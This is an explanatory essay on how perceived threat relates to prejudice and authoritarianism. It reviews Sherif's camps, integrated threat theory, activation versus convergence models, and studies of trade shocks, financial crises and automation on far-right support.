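The change is large, but it comes from only 20 boys. The researchers didn't ask these questions before the tournament because they feared making the boys suspicious, and they had no comparison camp without a tournament, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the dislike came from competing. The shared tasks worked because neither group seemed able to do them alone. If the Eagles could have restored the water by themselves, they might never have made friends with the Rattlers.

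### The adults at the camp

The psychologist Gina Perry went through Sherif's archives and interviewed some of the former campers and staff. In *The view from the boys* (2014), she argues that the adults did much more than watch. They ignored behavior that other camps would have stopped, and let the boys have food fights until two cooks threatened to quit. O. J. Harvey, who organized the camp, chose athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. According to Sherif's book, one of the boys found the matches used to burn the flag, but Perry writes that staff supplied them.

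Sherif and colleagues openly reported some of the staff's influence. They adjusted the scores for events only they judged, such as cabin inspections, to keep both groups hopeful. They also arranged for the Eagles to win the final treasure hunt because they feared that this smaller group would fall apart if it lost.

Perry's account of an earlier camp is more damaging. In 1953, at Middle Grove in New York State, the researchers let the boys make friends and then split the friends between two teams. When one team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, a counselor called the boys "soft". Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other, but the boys became angry with the staff instead. One boy found a notebook full of observations about the teams, which confirmed a rumor that the camp was an experiment. Sherif ended the study early.

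In *Journey to Robbers Cave*, Jennifer Bazar, assistant director of the National Museum of Psychology, describes the first camp, held in Connecticut in 1949. Bazar reports that competition did make the two groups hostile there, but the researchers failed to reconcile them. Playing together against an outside softball team united the groups only for a while and gave them a new enemy. So competition produced lasting hostility at two of the three camps, and shared goals ended the hostility at the only camp where the researchers tried a series of them.

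Perry's evidence also has limits. She explains in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018) that the men she interviewed often remembered little after 60 years, that the archive had blacked out much of the observers' notes, and that she invented some dialogue for her book about the camps. But the problem with the 1953 camp is clear without the dialogue. Even when adults tried to turn them against each other, boys who already had friends on the other team turned instead on the adults, whom they suspected of cheating both sides.

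This partly supports the theory, since the two teams had acquired a common opponent. It also suggests that competition creates enemies more easily when people trust whoever set the rules and have no earlier ties to their rivals.

### From competition to perceived threat

People can also feel threatened by a group that takes nothing from them. A man with a secure job may still worry that immigrants will change his town's holidays. In the 1990s the psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan built integrated threat theory to cover both kinds of worry. Stephan, Ybarra and colleagues (1998) used it in *Prejudice toward immigrants to Spain and Israel* to predict attitudes from four threats:

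- Realistic threats are dangers to a group's power, resources or well-being, such as losing jobs or suffering violence.
- Symbolic threats are dangers to its values and way of life, which people perceive when outsiders' values differ from their own.
- Intergroup anxiety is unease about dealing with outsiders in person.
- Negative stereotypes are beliefs that outsiders have bad traits and will behave accordingly.

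Later versions keep only the first two as basic threats. The Stephans and their colleagues came to think that stereotypes cause feelings of threat rather than being a kind of threat. Someone who believes a group is violent, for example, will expect its members to attack. Anxiety also doesn't quite fit on the list, because it is a feeling about meeting outsiders, not a belief about what they endanger.

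The two remaining threats closely match Buchanan and Powell's dangers. Attack, competition and disease are realistic threats, and newcomers who ignore local norms are a symbolic one. But the Stephans' theory is about perceived threats and doesn't explain how the response to them evolved, so evidence for it doesn't show that the response is innate.

Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006) combined the results of 95 samples and found that five types of threat were associated with more negative attitudes to outsiders. The strength of some of these relationships depended on the outgroup's status. Besides the Stephans' original four types, they examined threats to a group's self-esteem and to its distinctiveness.

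People who feel threatened by a group generally like it less, but this correlation is hard to interpret because of the questions researchers ask. A person who dislikes immigrants may agree that immigrants take jobs and undermine national values, even if he had no such worries before he disliked them.

### Experiments that create a threat

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who hears about a threat. In *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants* (2005), students read that a group of immigrants posed realistic threats, symbolic threats, both or neither. Those who read about both thought worst of the group. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* (Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili, 2018) reports a similar experiment with 611 students in the country of Georgia. Both kinds of threat affected how much distance students wanted to keep, but the effects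 depended on how religious the students were.

In *Humanitarian concerns and threat perceptions*, Hillenbrand, Martorano and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to real politics by showing Germans professionally made videos about Syrian refugees. A video that emphasized young refugee men made viewers perceive a greater cultural threat and reduced support for admitting refugees. Humanitarian messages could increase concern for refugees and support for some forms of aid. Fear and concern therefore seem to be at least partly separate, which is consistent with the difference between a negative γ and a positive one.

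But a message can change more than how threatened people feel. In *Double standards in the treatment of refugees* (2025), participants found Ukrainian refugees less threatening, and were more willing to help them, when the researchers described the refugees as Christian rather than Muslim. But participants also saw the Christians as more similar to themselves, so we can't tell whether they were more willing to help because they felt less threatened or because they felt more similar. For Syrian refugees, religion made no difference to perceived threat, similarity or willingness to help.

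### Does prejudice come first?

The psychologist Angela Bahns argues the opposite, that people who already dislike a group see it as threatening in order to justify their dislike. The experiments in her *Threat as justification of prejudice* used groups that participants knew almost nothing about. According to Wellesley College's *Study Reveals Latest Evidence That Prejudice Causes the Perception of Threat*, Bahns told 325 people that they were taking part in a study of attention and had them press the space bar whenever a certain country appeared on a screen. During the task, she conditioned them to feel good or bad about the unfamiliar groups.

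Participants then judged the groups they had learned to dislike to be more threatening, though nobody had told them of any danger. This did not happen when they received information about the threat that contradicted their feelings. Good information may therefore stop people from turning dislike into fear, but this does not protect a group that few people know anything about.

Since either can cause the other in a laboratory, researchers also ask which comes first in ordinary life. They survey the same people twice and estimate two equations:

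prejudice₂ = a·prejudice₁ + b·threat₁

threat₂ = c·threat₁ + d·prejudice₁

The small numbers mark the first and second surveys. If b is positive, people who felt more threatened in the first survey were more prejudiced in the second than their earlier prejudice would predict. If d is positive, prejudice predicts later feelings of threat in the same way.

Schlueter, Schmidt and Wagner (2008) used this method in *Disentangling the Causal Relations of Perceived Group Threat and Outgroup Derogation*. In surveys from Germany and Russia, perceived threat predicted later hostility to foreigners or minorities, but they found no support for the reverse. A more recent study, *Understanding Ingroup Identification and Intergroup Threat Dynamics in Multiethnic Contexts*, is more consistent with influence in both directions. Ethnic nationalism in the first survey predicted symbolic threat in the second,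 and symbolic threat predicted how strongly people later identified with their ethnic group. It measured attachment to one's own group rather than dislike of others, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result.

Surveys like these can mislead even when they follow people over time. Suppose that threat and prejudice have no effect on each other. In each survey, half the variation in both comes from some people being permanently more anxious than others, and the other half is chance. The equations would still give b = d = ⅓, because each answer gives some information about how anxious a person is. Newer methods reduce this problem by comparing each person with their own average. Lasting anxiety is a harder explanation to fit to a one-way result like Schlueter and colleagues', but it could still produce one if feelings of threat reflected it more closely than dislike did.

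### Favoritism with nothing at stake

Critics of realistic conflict theory point out that people favor their own group even without a conflict of interest. In experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971, boys from an English school learned that they belonged to one of two groups, supposedly based on something trivial, such as which of two painters they preferred. They did not know who else was in their group. Each boy then divided money between other boys and could not give any to himself.

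One set of choices ran from 7 points for a member of the boy's own group and 1 for a member of the other group, up to 19 and 25. Choosing 19 and 25 gives both recipients more, but it leaves the boy's own group behind. Choosing 7 and 1 instead gives his own side 12 fewer points and the other side 24 fewer. In Böhm and colleagues' formula, someone would make that choice only if γ were below −α/2, meaning he cared more than half as much about the other side losing a point as about his own side gaining one. Fairness influenced the boys too, but they tended to give up some of their own group's money to stay ahead.

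One explanation is that people's self-esteem depends partly on their groups, so they feel better when their group does better. The evidence for this is mixed. In a 1998 review described by Rivera et al. (2024), more studies supported the idea that favoring one's group raises self-esteem than the idea that low self-esteem leads to favoritism. A later analysis of 34 studies found more favoritism among people with high self-esteem.

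Robbers Cave also partly supports the critics. Before the Rattlers had seen the other group, they heard boys playing on what they considered their ball field and resented the intrusion.

Supporters of the theory can reply that these experiments are better evidence about favoritism than about hostility. Brewer's review found that the bias nearly disappears when people have to hand out losses instead of money. Participants may also expect members of their own group to favor them in return, which would give them a stake in the outcome. Competition is evidently not necessary for favoritism, but it may still turn a mild preference into open hostility, such as flag burning.

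### Whose interests?

Hainmueller and Hopkins (2014) reviewed studies of attitudes toward immigration in North America and Western Europe and concluded that explanations based on personal economic interest "have fared poorly". Attitudes depend more on whether people think immigration harms the nation, especially its culture and to a lesser extent its economy. This is a different difficulty for the view that competition causes prejudice, because if that view were right, the people most hostile to immigrants should be those who compete with them for work.

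*Fixed-term work contracts and anti-immigration attitudes* (2023) tests whether competition for jobs makes workers more hostile to immigration. Workers on temporary contracts will soon have to compete for a job again, so they should feel more threatened than permanent employees. But in surveys from 18 Western European countries, they were slightly less hostile to immigration. When German workers moved from a temporary to a permanent contract, their attitudes did not change.

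The theory's supporters can answer that it was always about the interests of groups. At the first baseball game at Robbers Cave, the loudest Rattler was Everett, who was not playing. An injured boy who was also sitting out arrived late and began yelling insults before he had spoken to anyone. But both boys had a personal stake, since each would have received a knife if the Rattlers had won the tournament.

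This answer preserves the theory but makes it harder to test. Researchers can check whether a worker's contract is temporary, but harm to the nation is largely a matter of opinion, and people who dislike immigrants may believe in the harm because of that dislike. Better evidence would come from events that people did not choose, such as a sudden loss of local jobs to imports.

### Which links are established

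The theory is right only if competition makes people feel threatened, threat makes them prejudiced, and prejudice makes them treat outsiders worse. Experiments have established that threat causes prejudice, at least for short-term attitudes, since people randomly assigned to be told that a group is threatening think worse of it. Bahns's experiments establish that prejudice can also make people feel threatened. It remains unknown how much of the everyday correlation between threat and prejudice comes from each effect.

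There is less evidence that real competition starts the process. It comes mainly from Sherif's camps, where adults encouraged the conflict, and the studies of workers show little sign of such an effect. On the last link, from prejudice to discrimination, *Prejudice and group-related behavior in Germany* (2008) reports that prejudice predicted people's later intentions to discriminate and accounted for much of the connection between threat and those intentions. But people were reporting what they would do, and surveys over time can't rule out every other cause.

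If dislike can create a sense of threat, making a powerful group safer may not be enough to make it more inclusive. Members who already despise people whose labor nobody needs might come to see them as a threat even if they pose none.

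## Whether threat makes people more authoritarian

Most studies of threat and prejudice report average effects, which can hide large differences between people. After a terrorist attack, one person may want the borders closed while another's views stay the same. Many political psychologists think the reaction depends partly on a person's authoritarian predisposition, a lasting preference for sameness and obedience over difference and personal freedom.

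Researchers often measure authoritarianism by asking people which qualities they prefer in children. *Personality traits are directly associated with anti-black prejudice in the United States* describes the four choices that American election surveys offer: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, self-reliance or obedience, and being considerate or being well behaved. Someone who chooses respect, good manners and obedience, but prefers a considerate child to a well-behaved one, scores 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most authoritarian.

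The questions avoid politics so that the measure doesn't include the attitudes it is meant to explain. If a survey asked whether the government should crush troublemakers, a high score would hardly explain why someone supports a crackdown. Many studies instead use a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which is closer to those attitudes because it asks about tradition, authority and punishing people who break norms.

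Threat could therefore change the predisposition itself, or only the attitudes that people with a given predisposition express. The predisposition seems fairly stable. *What Are You Afraid of?* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) reports three British surveys between April 2016 and May 2017, the last shortly after a terrorist attack near Parliament. Average scores on the predisposition were 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45, and individuals' scores correlated at about 0.75 between surveys.

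Authoritarianism can become more important in politics even when nobody's predisposition to it changes. The Democratic Strategist (2006) argues that this happened in the United States when gay marriage and the war on terror became leading issues.

### Does threat widen the gap or close it?

Feldman and Stenner argue in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism* (1997), as does Stenner in a 2005 book, that a predisposition to authoritarianism has little effect until people perceive a normative threat. This is a danger to the values and authorities that unite a group, or what Stenner calls "oneness and sameness" in Pacific Standard's *Authoritarianism*. It overlaps with symbolic threat but needn't involve outsiders. Even a country with no immigration faces a normative threat if its citizens despise their leaders and disagree widely with each other.

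In this activation model, people high in the predisposition become less tolerant under normative threat. People low in it enjoy diversity, so they stay as they were or become more tolerant. Stenner and Haidt summarize the idea in *Authoritarianism in America* as a product:

intolerance of difference = authoritarian predisposition × normative threat

Taken literally, this would mean that nobody is intolerant in the absence of threat. A more flexible equation is

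I = a + b·P + c·T + d·P·T

where I is intolerance, P is the predisposition and T is threat, with P and T running from 0 to 1. Going from no threat to the highest threat changes a person's intolerance by c + d·P. If d is positive, as in the activation model, threat widens the gap between high and low scorers. If d is negative, threat narrows it.

Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, found in two national surveys that the gap between high and low scorers on authoritarianism narrowed under perceived threat. High scorers tended to favor aggressive policies and limits on civil liberties whether or not they felt threatened by terrorism, while low scorers moved toward these views when they felt threatened. *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition* cites several other studies in which threat changed the views of low scorers but not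 high scorers. One explanation is that people who feel they have lost control of their lives want an authority to take control for them.

The invented numbers in this table show the two patterns on a 100-point scale of intolerance, for people at the two ends of the predisposition:

| | No threat | High threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation model, low scorers | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Activation model, high scorers | 40 | 80 | +40 |
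| Hetherington and Suhay's pattern, low scorers | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Hetherington and Suhay's pattern, high scorers | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In the activation model, low and high scorers on authoritarianism are similarly intolerant when threat is low, and the gap between them widens as threat rises. In Hetherington and Suhay's pattern, the gap is wide when threat is low and narrows as threat rises, because low scorers become more intolerant while high scorers stay the same. Hetherington and Weiler (2012), in *Threat and Authoritarianism*, call the first outcome polarization and the second convergence.

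If half the population is in each group, average intolerance rises by 15 points under either pattern, so a researcher who measured only the average could not tell the patterns apart. Under convergence, the people who are most tolerant in safe times change most when they are frightened, which fits the luxury-good hypothesis well. Under activation, those people stay tolerant, and the danger to an inclusive society comes from their more conformist neighbors.

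Convergence can also be an illusion, because a person who already gives the most hawkish answer to every question can't give a more hawkish one after an attack, even if he has become angrier.

### The Manchester bombing

Stevens and Banducci think both patterns are real. They argue that physical danger moves low scorers, while normative threat moves high scorers.

They tested this with a survey that was already under way when a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on May 22, 2017, during a general election campaign. Their main analysis covered about 4,000 people, nearly half of whom answered after the bombing. In the survey as a whole, the share of respondents who named terrorism or a related issue as the country's most important problem rose from 12 to 33 percent.

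The researchers treated that answer as a sign of physical threat. They measured normative threat by how far people placed themselves from the two main parties and their leaders on a left-right scale. The table gives the estimated attitudes of people at each end of the predisposition, where 1 is the most conservative answer:

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling British rather than European, as terrorist threat rises | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
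| Putting immigration control before EU trade, as terrorist threat rises | 0.22 → 0.40 | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Feeling British rather than European, as normative threat rises | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| Putting immigration control before EU trade, as normative threat rises | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

Terrorist threat narrowed the gap and normative threat widened it. This could explain why Hetherington and Suhay saw only convergence after September 11, 2001. Americans felt physically threatened, but their society seemed united. Republicans and Democrats sang together on the Capitol steps, and trust in government soared. In Britain, by contrast, the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn linked the attacks there to foreign policy and police cuts, and newspapers attacked him for his past associations with the Irish Republican Army. Stevens and Banducci also analyzed an American survey that questioned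 the same people between 2000 and 2004, and its results were consistent with their account.

The explanation is attractive, but the measures are weak. The researchers counted answers such as "we need to close the borders" as concern about terrorism, so part of the link with immigration attitudes comes from the measure itself. The measure of normative threat has a similar problem. Among people far from both main parties, low scorers are probably well to the left and high scorers well to the right, so their opinions would differ sharply even if neither group felt threatened. These problems are less worrying because Stevens and Banducci got the same pattern with other measures, including dissatisfaction with British democracy.

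They also compared different people before and after the bombing, so they didn't track whether any individual changed. The bombing's estimated effect through both kinds of threat was small. It moved high scorers 5.9 points out of 100 toward immigration control and low scorers 3.7 points. On British identity, it moved high scorers 0.7 points and low scorers 2.1.

### Threats around the world

People facing a danger may simply want whatever policy seems likely to deal with it. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, examined six kinds of threat and five political beliefs among 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. Greater threat went with more right-wing beliefs in six of the 30 pairings and with more left-wing beliefs in nine. The other 15 associations were not statistically significant.

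People who worried about war and terrorism tended to hold more conservative cultural views, while those who had gone without food, medicine or income were more likely to want incomes made more equal. These patterns also varied by country. Americans who worried more about violence placed themselves further to the right, but people in Kazakhstan who worried more about it placed themselves further to the left, by almost as much.

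One of the beliefs, that scarce jobs should go to citizens before immigrants and to men before women, comes close to moral exclusion. People who feared violence or had experienced poverty agreed with it more, but people who reported racism and police interference in their neighborhoods agreed with it less, perhaps because they saw the authorities as the danger.

Experiments also show that threats can move people to the left. *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, a 2025 systematic review, describes three studies by Eadeh and Chang in which threats involving health care, pollution and finance increased support for liberal policies.

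But political beliefs aren't the same as authoritarianism. In *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), Lucian Conway measured support for autocracy among 84,677 people. Those who reported greater realistic threat were more supportive of it. The link held on the left and the right, and in Western and non-Western countries, though it was stronger on the right and in the West.

*Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* (Dolan, 2025) measures these attitudes with survey questions about rule by a strong leader, the army or unelected experts. The threats included crime and hunger, but also voter intimidation and biased media. Someone who has seen thugs outside a polling station may lose faith in elections without feeling any hostility to outsiders. The data come from a single round of surveys, so they can't show whether the threat came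 before the authoritarian attitudes.

Threat may not have made people more authoritarian. Farkhari, Scharbert and colleagues (2025), in *Right‐wing authoritarianism and perceptions that minoritized groups pose a threat*, studied the link in the other direction and found that more authoritarian people were more likely to see minorities as threatening. This resembles Bahns's finding that dislike can create a sense of threat. *The complicated but solvable threat-politics relationship* (2022) proposes that threat and politics influence each other, partly because attempts to replicate earlier one-way results have failed.

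Experiments give better evidence that threat can weaken support for democracy, at least briefly. *Democratic and Authoritarian Government Preferences in Times of Crisis* reports three studies with 1,021 participants. People who considered hypothetical threats viewed representative government less favorably and undemocratic alternatives relatively more favorably. Foreign threats had a larger effect than domestic ones. Participants also cared less about fair procedures in a crisis, which matters for anyone who relies on those procedures for protection.

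### More authoritarian, but no more xenophobic

Support for stronger authority can rise without a rise in dislike of foreigners. *Associations of political orientation, xenophobia, right-wing authoritarianism, and concern of COVID-19* (Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2021) compared 598 responses from Americans when the perceived threat from the pandemic was low with 309 when it was heightened. Right-wing authoritarianism was higher when there were more infections, but xenophobia was not.

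One possible reason is that authoritarianism has several parts. *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* distinguishes submission to authority from aggression and from attachment to convention, and cites longitudinal research suggesting that submission can fluctuate with threat. For example, a woman who wants everyone to obey a lockdown is more submissive to authority, but she does not necessarily think worse of immigrants.

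Other pandemic studies seem to favor the activation model. Hartman, Stocks and colleagues (2021), in *The authoritarian dynamic during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 2,025 adults in the United Kingdom and 1,041 in Ireland early in the first lockdowns. Authoritarianism was more strongly associated with anti-immigrant attitudes among people who were more anxious about the virus. *The role of the COVID-19 impersonal threat* reports a similar pattern in Italy. This fits poorly with Stevens and Banducci's account, in which a physical danger such as a virus should mainly affect low scorers. But lockdowns also disrupted ordinary life and divided opinion, so people may have felt a normative threat as well.

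These results don't necessarily conflict with the Dutch surveys in which attitudes to immigrants did not change. Under the activation model, using the invented numbers above, the average would not change in a population with four low scorers for every high scorer, because four falls of 10 points cancel one rise of 40. Fan and colleagues did not separate their participants by authoritarian predisposition, so they could have missed opposite changes in the two groups.

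Some evidence goes against this possibility. *Were Americans' Political Attitudes Linked to Objective Threats From COVID-19?* (2021) found no consistent, meaningful link between the pandemic's severity and political attitudes, regardless of participants' ideology. But ideology is only a rough guide to the predisposition. A better test would measure the predisposition before a crisis, then question the same people several times during and after it.

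### Predicting how a small group would react

Suppose ten people rule a country, eight of them low scorers and two high scorers. With the same invented numbers, high threat would leave the group's average intolerance unchanged under activation but raise it by 24 points under convergence. With eight high scorers and two low scorers, the average would rise by 30 points under activation and 6 under convergence. The population's average rise of 15 points would be a poor forecast in all four cases.

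Rulers are also unlikely to be a random sample of the population. A founder may end up with a group of high scorers by choosing colleagues for their obedience, or low scorers by choosing them for their originality. If one member makes all the decisions, the others' reactions may hardly matter.

If Stevens and Banducci are right, the kind of threat would matter as well. Low scorers in power might tolerate insults and protests but turn harsh after an attack on their own lives, while high scorers might turn harsh as soon as people stopped respecting them.

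The predisposition could also help answer Clarke's question of whether adults respond to danger. A stable trait that affects how strongly people react would fit the version of Buchanan and Powell's theory that combines developmental and facultative responses. But we can't tell from stable adult scores whether the trait comes from childhood conditions, genes or both.

These studies don't show that people who score low on authoritarianism would, if in power, look after people whose labor they didn't need. A preference for independent, curious children may make someone comfortable with people unlike herself, but the studies did not test whether it makes her willing to pay for their food.

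## Whether economic shocks raise hostility to outsiders

Dislike of immigrants may lead people to say their jobs are in danger, but it doesn't cause factories to close. Economists have therefore studied how politics changes when many people lose work through no choice of their own. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, and many factories in richer countries shut. If economic threat makes people more hostile to outsiders, hostility should have grown most in the places that lost the most jobs.

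### Isolating a trade shock

Imports from China hit furniture makers much harder than, say, paper mills, so researchers compare regions that specialized in different goods before the imports arrived. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, calculate how exposed each American region was by adding up, over all its industries:

share of the region's workers in the industry × (growth in Chinese imports ÷ size of the US market)

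Suppose Americans buy $50 billion of furniture and $50 billion of paper a year. Annual imports from China then grow by $5 billion for furniture and $0.5 billion for paper, which is 10 percent of the first market and 1 percent of the second. Two invented regions each have 15 percent of their workers in these industries:

| | Workers in furniture | Workers in paper | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10% | 5% | 1.05 points |
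| Region B | 5% | 10% | 0.60 points |

If a nationalist party then gains 5 points in region A and 3 in region B, researchers attribute the 2-point difference to region A's extra 0.45 points of exposure. They ignore the 3-point gain common to both regions, since anything could have caused it.

Imports also rise when Americans are buying more of everything, which is good for American factories too. To address this, Autor and colleagues use the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Australia and Germany. If Australians also start buying Chinese furniture, it is probably because Chinese factories have improved. The method still assumes that furniture regions would otherwise have changed politically in the same way as paper regions, so the researchers control for factors such as education, race and earlier voting.

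### Votes in America and Europe

Autor and colleagues compare congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure, which differ by 0.49 points. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. Fox News's share of the cable news audience rose by 5.2 points more there between 2004 and 2012. Donations from strongly liberal and strongly conservative donors grew faster in more exposed districts, but donations from moderates did not.

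Conservative Republicans made the gains in counties with a white majority, and liberal Democrats made them in the other counties. Between 2002 and 2016, the liberal Democrats' chance of winning there rose by 21.5 points more in more exposed places than in less exposed ones. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely, and they call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive".

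The same loss of work pushed white and minority areas in opposite political directions. One explanation resembles realistic conflict theory. Trade shocks increased the number of people claiming government benefits and reduced local tax revenue. With less public money available, each group may have backed the politicians it expected to take its side.

However, the Republicans' overall share of the vote in congressional elections did not rise detectably. They seem to have gained a few points in close races and lost some in districts they were winning easily. A small change in how people vote can therefore cause a large change in who wins, so the 11.8 points are a poor measure of how many voters changed their minds about anyone.

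Stanig and Colantone (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied the growth in Chinese imports to Western Europe between 1988 and 2007 and concluded that it was a key cause of the revival of nationalism there. Regions more exposed to these imports gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. Stanig and Colantone put this down partly to governments' failure to compensate the people who lost out.

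Hays, Lim and Spoon argue that economic shocks affect votes by first changing what people believe. Bisbee and Rosendorff (2021) report that Hays and colleagues found more hostility to immigrants in economically vulnerable regions, and other researchers link Chinese imports to worse attitudes toward immigrants and minorities. But Hays and colleagues point out that individuals who lose from trade are no more likely than others to support right-wing populists, while people living in exposed regions are. A teacher in a furniture town may react as strongly as a laid-off carpenter, which would help explain why German workers' attitudes to immigration did not improve when they got permanent contracts.

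### Authoritarian values in Britain

In *The Economic Origins of Authoritarian Values*, Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues measured values instead of votes. They surveyed 1,913 British adults in 2017 and calculated how much Chinese imports had grown in each person's local labor market between 1991 and 2007. People in areas with an import shock two standard deviations larger scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on authoritarian values. The researchers estimate that a difference of this size would have added about four percentage points to the vote to leave the European Union, which won with 52 percent.

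Their scale has separate questions for aggression, submission and attachment to convention. Only aggression was clearly linked to imports. People in harder-hit areas were more likely to favor strong punishments and the use of force against those who threaten authority, but they were not noticeably more willing to believe their leaders. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues suggest that people who expected to provide for a family, and then could not, became frustrated and so more aggressive in general. In the pandemic, submission may have risen rather than aggression.

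The study had no survey of the same people from before the shock. Less authoritarian people might also have moved away from declining towns, though the data on who had moved gave little sign of this. Surveys from 1993 and 1994 found similar attitudes to crime, obedience and tradition in the areas that imports later hit hardest and the areas they barely affected. This comparison is reassuring but covers only 41 local labor markets.

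The findings also bear on Clarke's question about whether adults can change. If the response were developmental, the shock should have most affected people who were children at the time. If anything, the effect was strongest among people who were middle-aged in 2017, most of whom were already adults when most of the imports arrived. This is some evidence for a facultative response, although wanting harsh punishment for criminals is not the same as disliking foreigners.

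### Why financial crises are different

Buchanan and Powell say that xenophobia tends to rise in severe downturns. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) tested a similar idea with more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries. Far-right parties won an average of about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. Adjusting for growth and inflation reduces the estimated rise to about 30 percent, which would take a party from 10 percent of the vote to 13. Far-left parties made no comparable gains.

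The far right did not make similar gains after ordinary recessions, or after very deep slumps without a banking crisis, in which the economy shrank by an average of 5.8 percent a year. The luxury-good hypothesis does not easily explain this, because losing its income makes a family just as poor whether or not a bank has failed. Perhaps a banking crisis makes people angrier because they can blame someone for it. Funke and colleagues note that the far right often blames minorities or foreigners.

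The effect also fades. In an article for the think tank Bruegel, Cohen-Setton quotes the same researchers as saying that far-right voting no longer differs significantly from its historical average ten years after a crisis. Ten years is too short for a new generation to replace the old one, so many of the voters who moved to the far right must have moved back or stopped voting.

### Robots and immigrants

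Automation takes work away without involving foreigners, so it should be a cleaner test of whether losing work is enough to turn people against outsiders. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated what work each person would probably have done before automation. They didn't rely on people's present jobs because a man who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a van would look safe.

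Suppose a man with a certain education and home region would have had a 60 percent chance of factory work and a 40 percent chance of shop work. If factory jobs score 0.8 for how easily machines can do them and shop jobs score 0.2, his weighted average is 0.56. A neighbor with a 10 percent chance of factory work and a 90 percent chance of shop work averages 0.26. Both are more exposed if their country installs robots quickly, but the man is more exposed than his neighbor.

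More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for nativism (the belief that a country should put its native-born people first), fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. These controls strengthen the evidence that exposure affects how people vote, but weaken the evidence that it makes them hostile to outsiders. If the radical right's new voters had become hostile to immigrants because they lost their jobs to robots, controlling for nativism should remove much of the link. Nativism, as measured, does not explain the link that remains. An earlier working paper by Anelli and the same colleagues suggests other reasons for it, since more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt they had less influence over politics.

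Psychologists have studied more directly how automation affects feelings about outsiders, with conflicting results. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020) found that people who worry more about automation tend to view immigrants more negatively. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) found that thinking about robots can make the differences between humans seem smaller, which should reduce prejudice.

Both could be right, because someone who expects fewer jobs may see an immigrant as a rival for those that remain, while someone who compares people with machines may notice how much people have in common, much as Sherif's campers briefly united against an outside team. A good way to test this would be to tell some participants that robots will take jobs and others only that robots are unlike humans, then ask everyone about the same group of immigrants. Someone who owns the robots is unlikely to react in either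 way, since he isn't competing for a job and has no reason to see his own machines as an opposing group.

AI may threaten different workers than robots have. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?*, a study of 26 European countries, starts from the observation that robots have mainly affected mid-skilled workers, whereas AI may replace mental work. Education may not protect people from the political effects. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* reports that feeling vulnerable to technology affects which parties educated people prefer, and presents this as further evidence that technological change affects support for right-wing populists.

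### From votes to moral exclusion

Moral exclusion means seeing people as outside the group to whom rules of fairness apply. A vote for a radical-right party is a poor measure of it because parties offer many policies at once. A laid-off worker might choose such a party for its promised tariffs and put up with what it says about minorities. People can also want a tariff on Chinese furniture without any ill will toward Chinese people. Autor and colleagues cite research in which American legislators from exposed districts became more favorable to protectionist bills, whether their seats were safely Republican or safely Democratic.

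Politicians also decide which explanations voters hear. Immigrants didn't close the furniture factory, so someone has to persuade voters to blame them for it. Autor and colleagues suspect that hard times strengthen people's attachment to their own group, which politicians then exploit. In Sweden, the right-wing parties in Funke and colleagues' data won less than 1 percent of the vote in 1988. After the financial crisis of 1990, they won 6.8 percent, and a new party, New Democracy, won 25 seats. Some Swedes may have held its views for years but had no party that shared them.

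Labor unions used to offer a different explanation, which blamed employers rather than foreigners. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the decline of unions is probably part of the reason the reaction to automation and globalization has been right-wing.

Others think the cause is cultural, with older and less educated people reacting against decades of liberal change. The British survey gives this view some support. On its five-point scale, university graduates scored 0.23 points lower on authoritarian values than people with only basic school qualifications, while a doubling of the import shock was associated with a difference of only about 0.05 points. But the two explanations are compatible, as Colantone and Stanig recognize in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (2019). Ballard-Rosa and colleagues go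 further and argue that economic decline is one of the things that change people's values.

Losing work to foreign competition can even make people more generous. Scheve and Serlin, in *The German Trade Shock and the Rise of the Neo-Welfare State*, studied Britain between 1880 and 1910, when German imports put many people out of work. People came to see employment as less secure and the poor as more deserving of help, which contributed to the growth of the welfare state. A similar shock helped nationalists a century later, so economic loss alone can't determine whom people blame.

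### The people who gain

Nearly all of this evidence is about people who lose from a shock or live near those who do. Autor and colleagues exclude American exports to China, so they miss the regions that sold more because China was growing. Their method would also miss most other people who gained. Shoppers in both region A and region B can buy cheaper furniture, and shareholders in retail chains may live in either. If getting richer made these people more or less generous to outsiders, that change would be part of the 3 points that the comparison leaves out.

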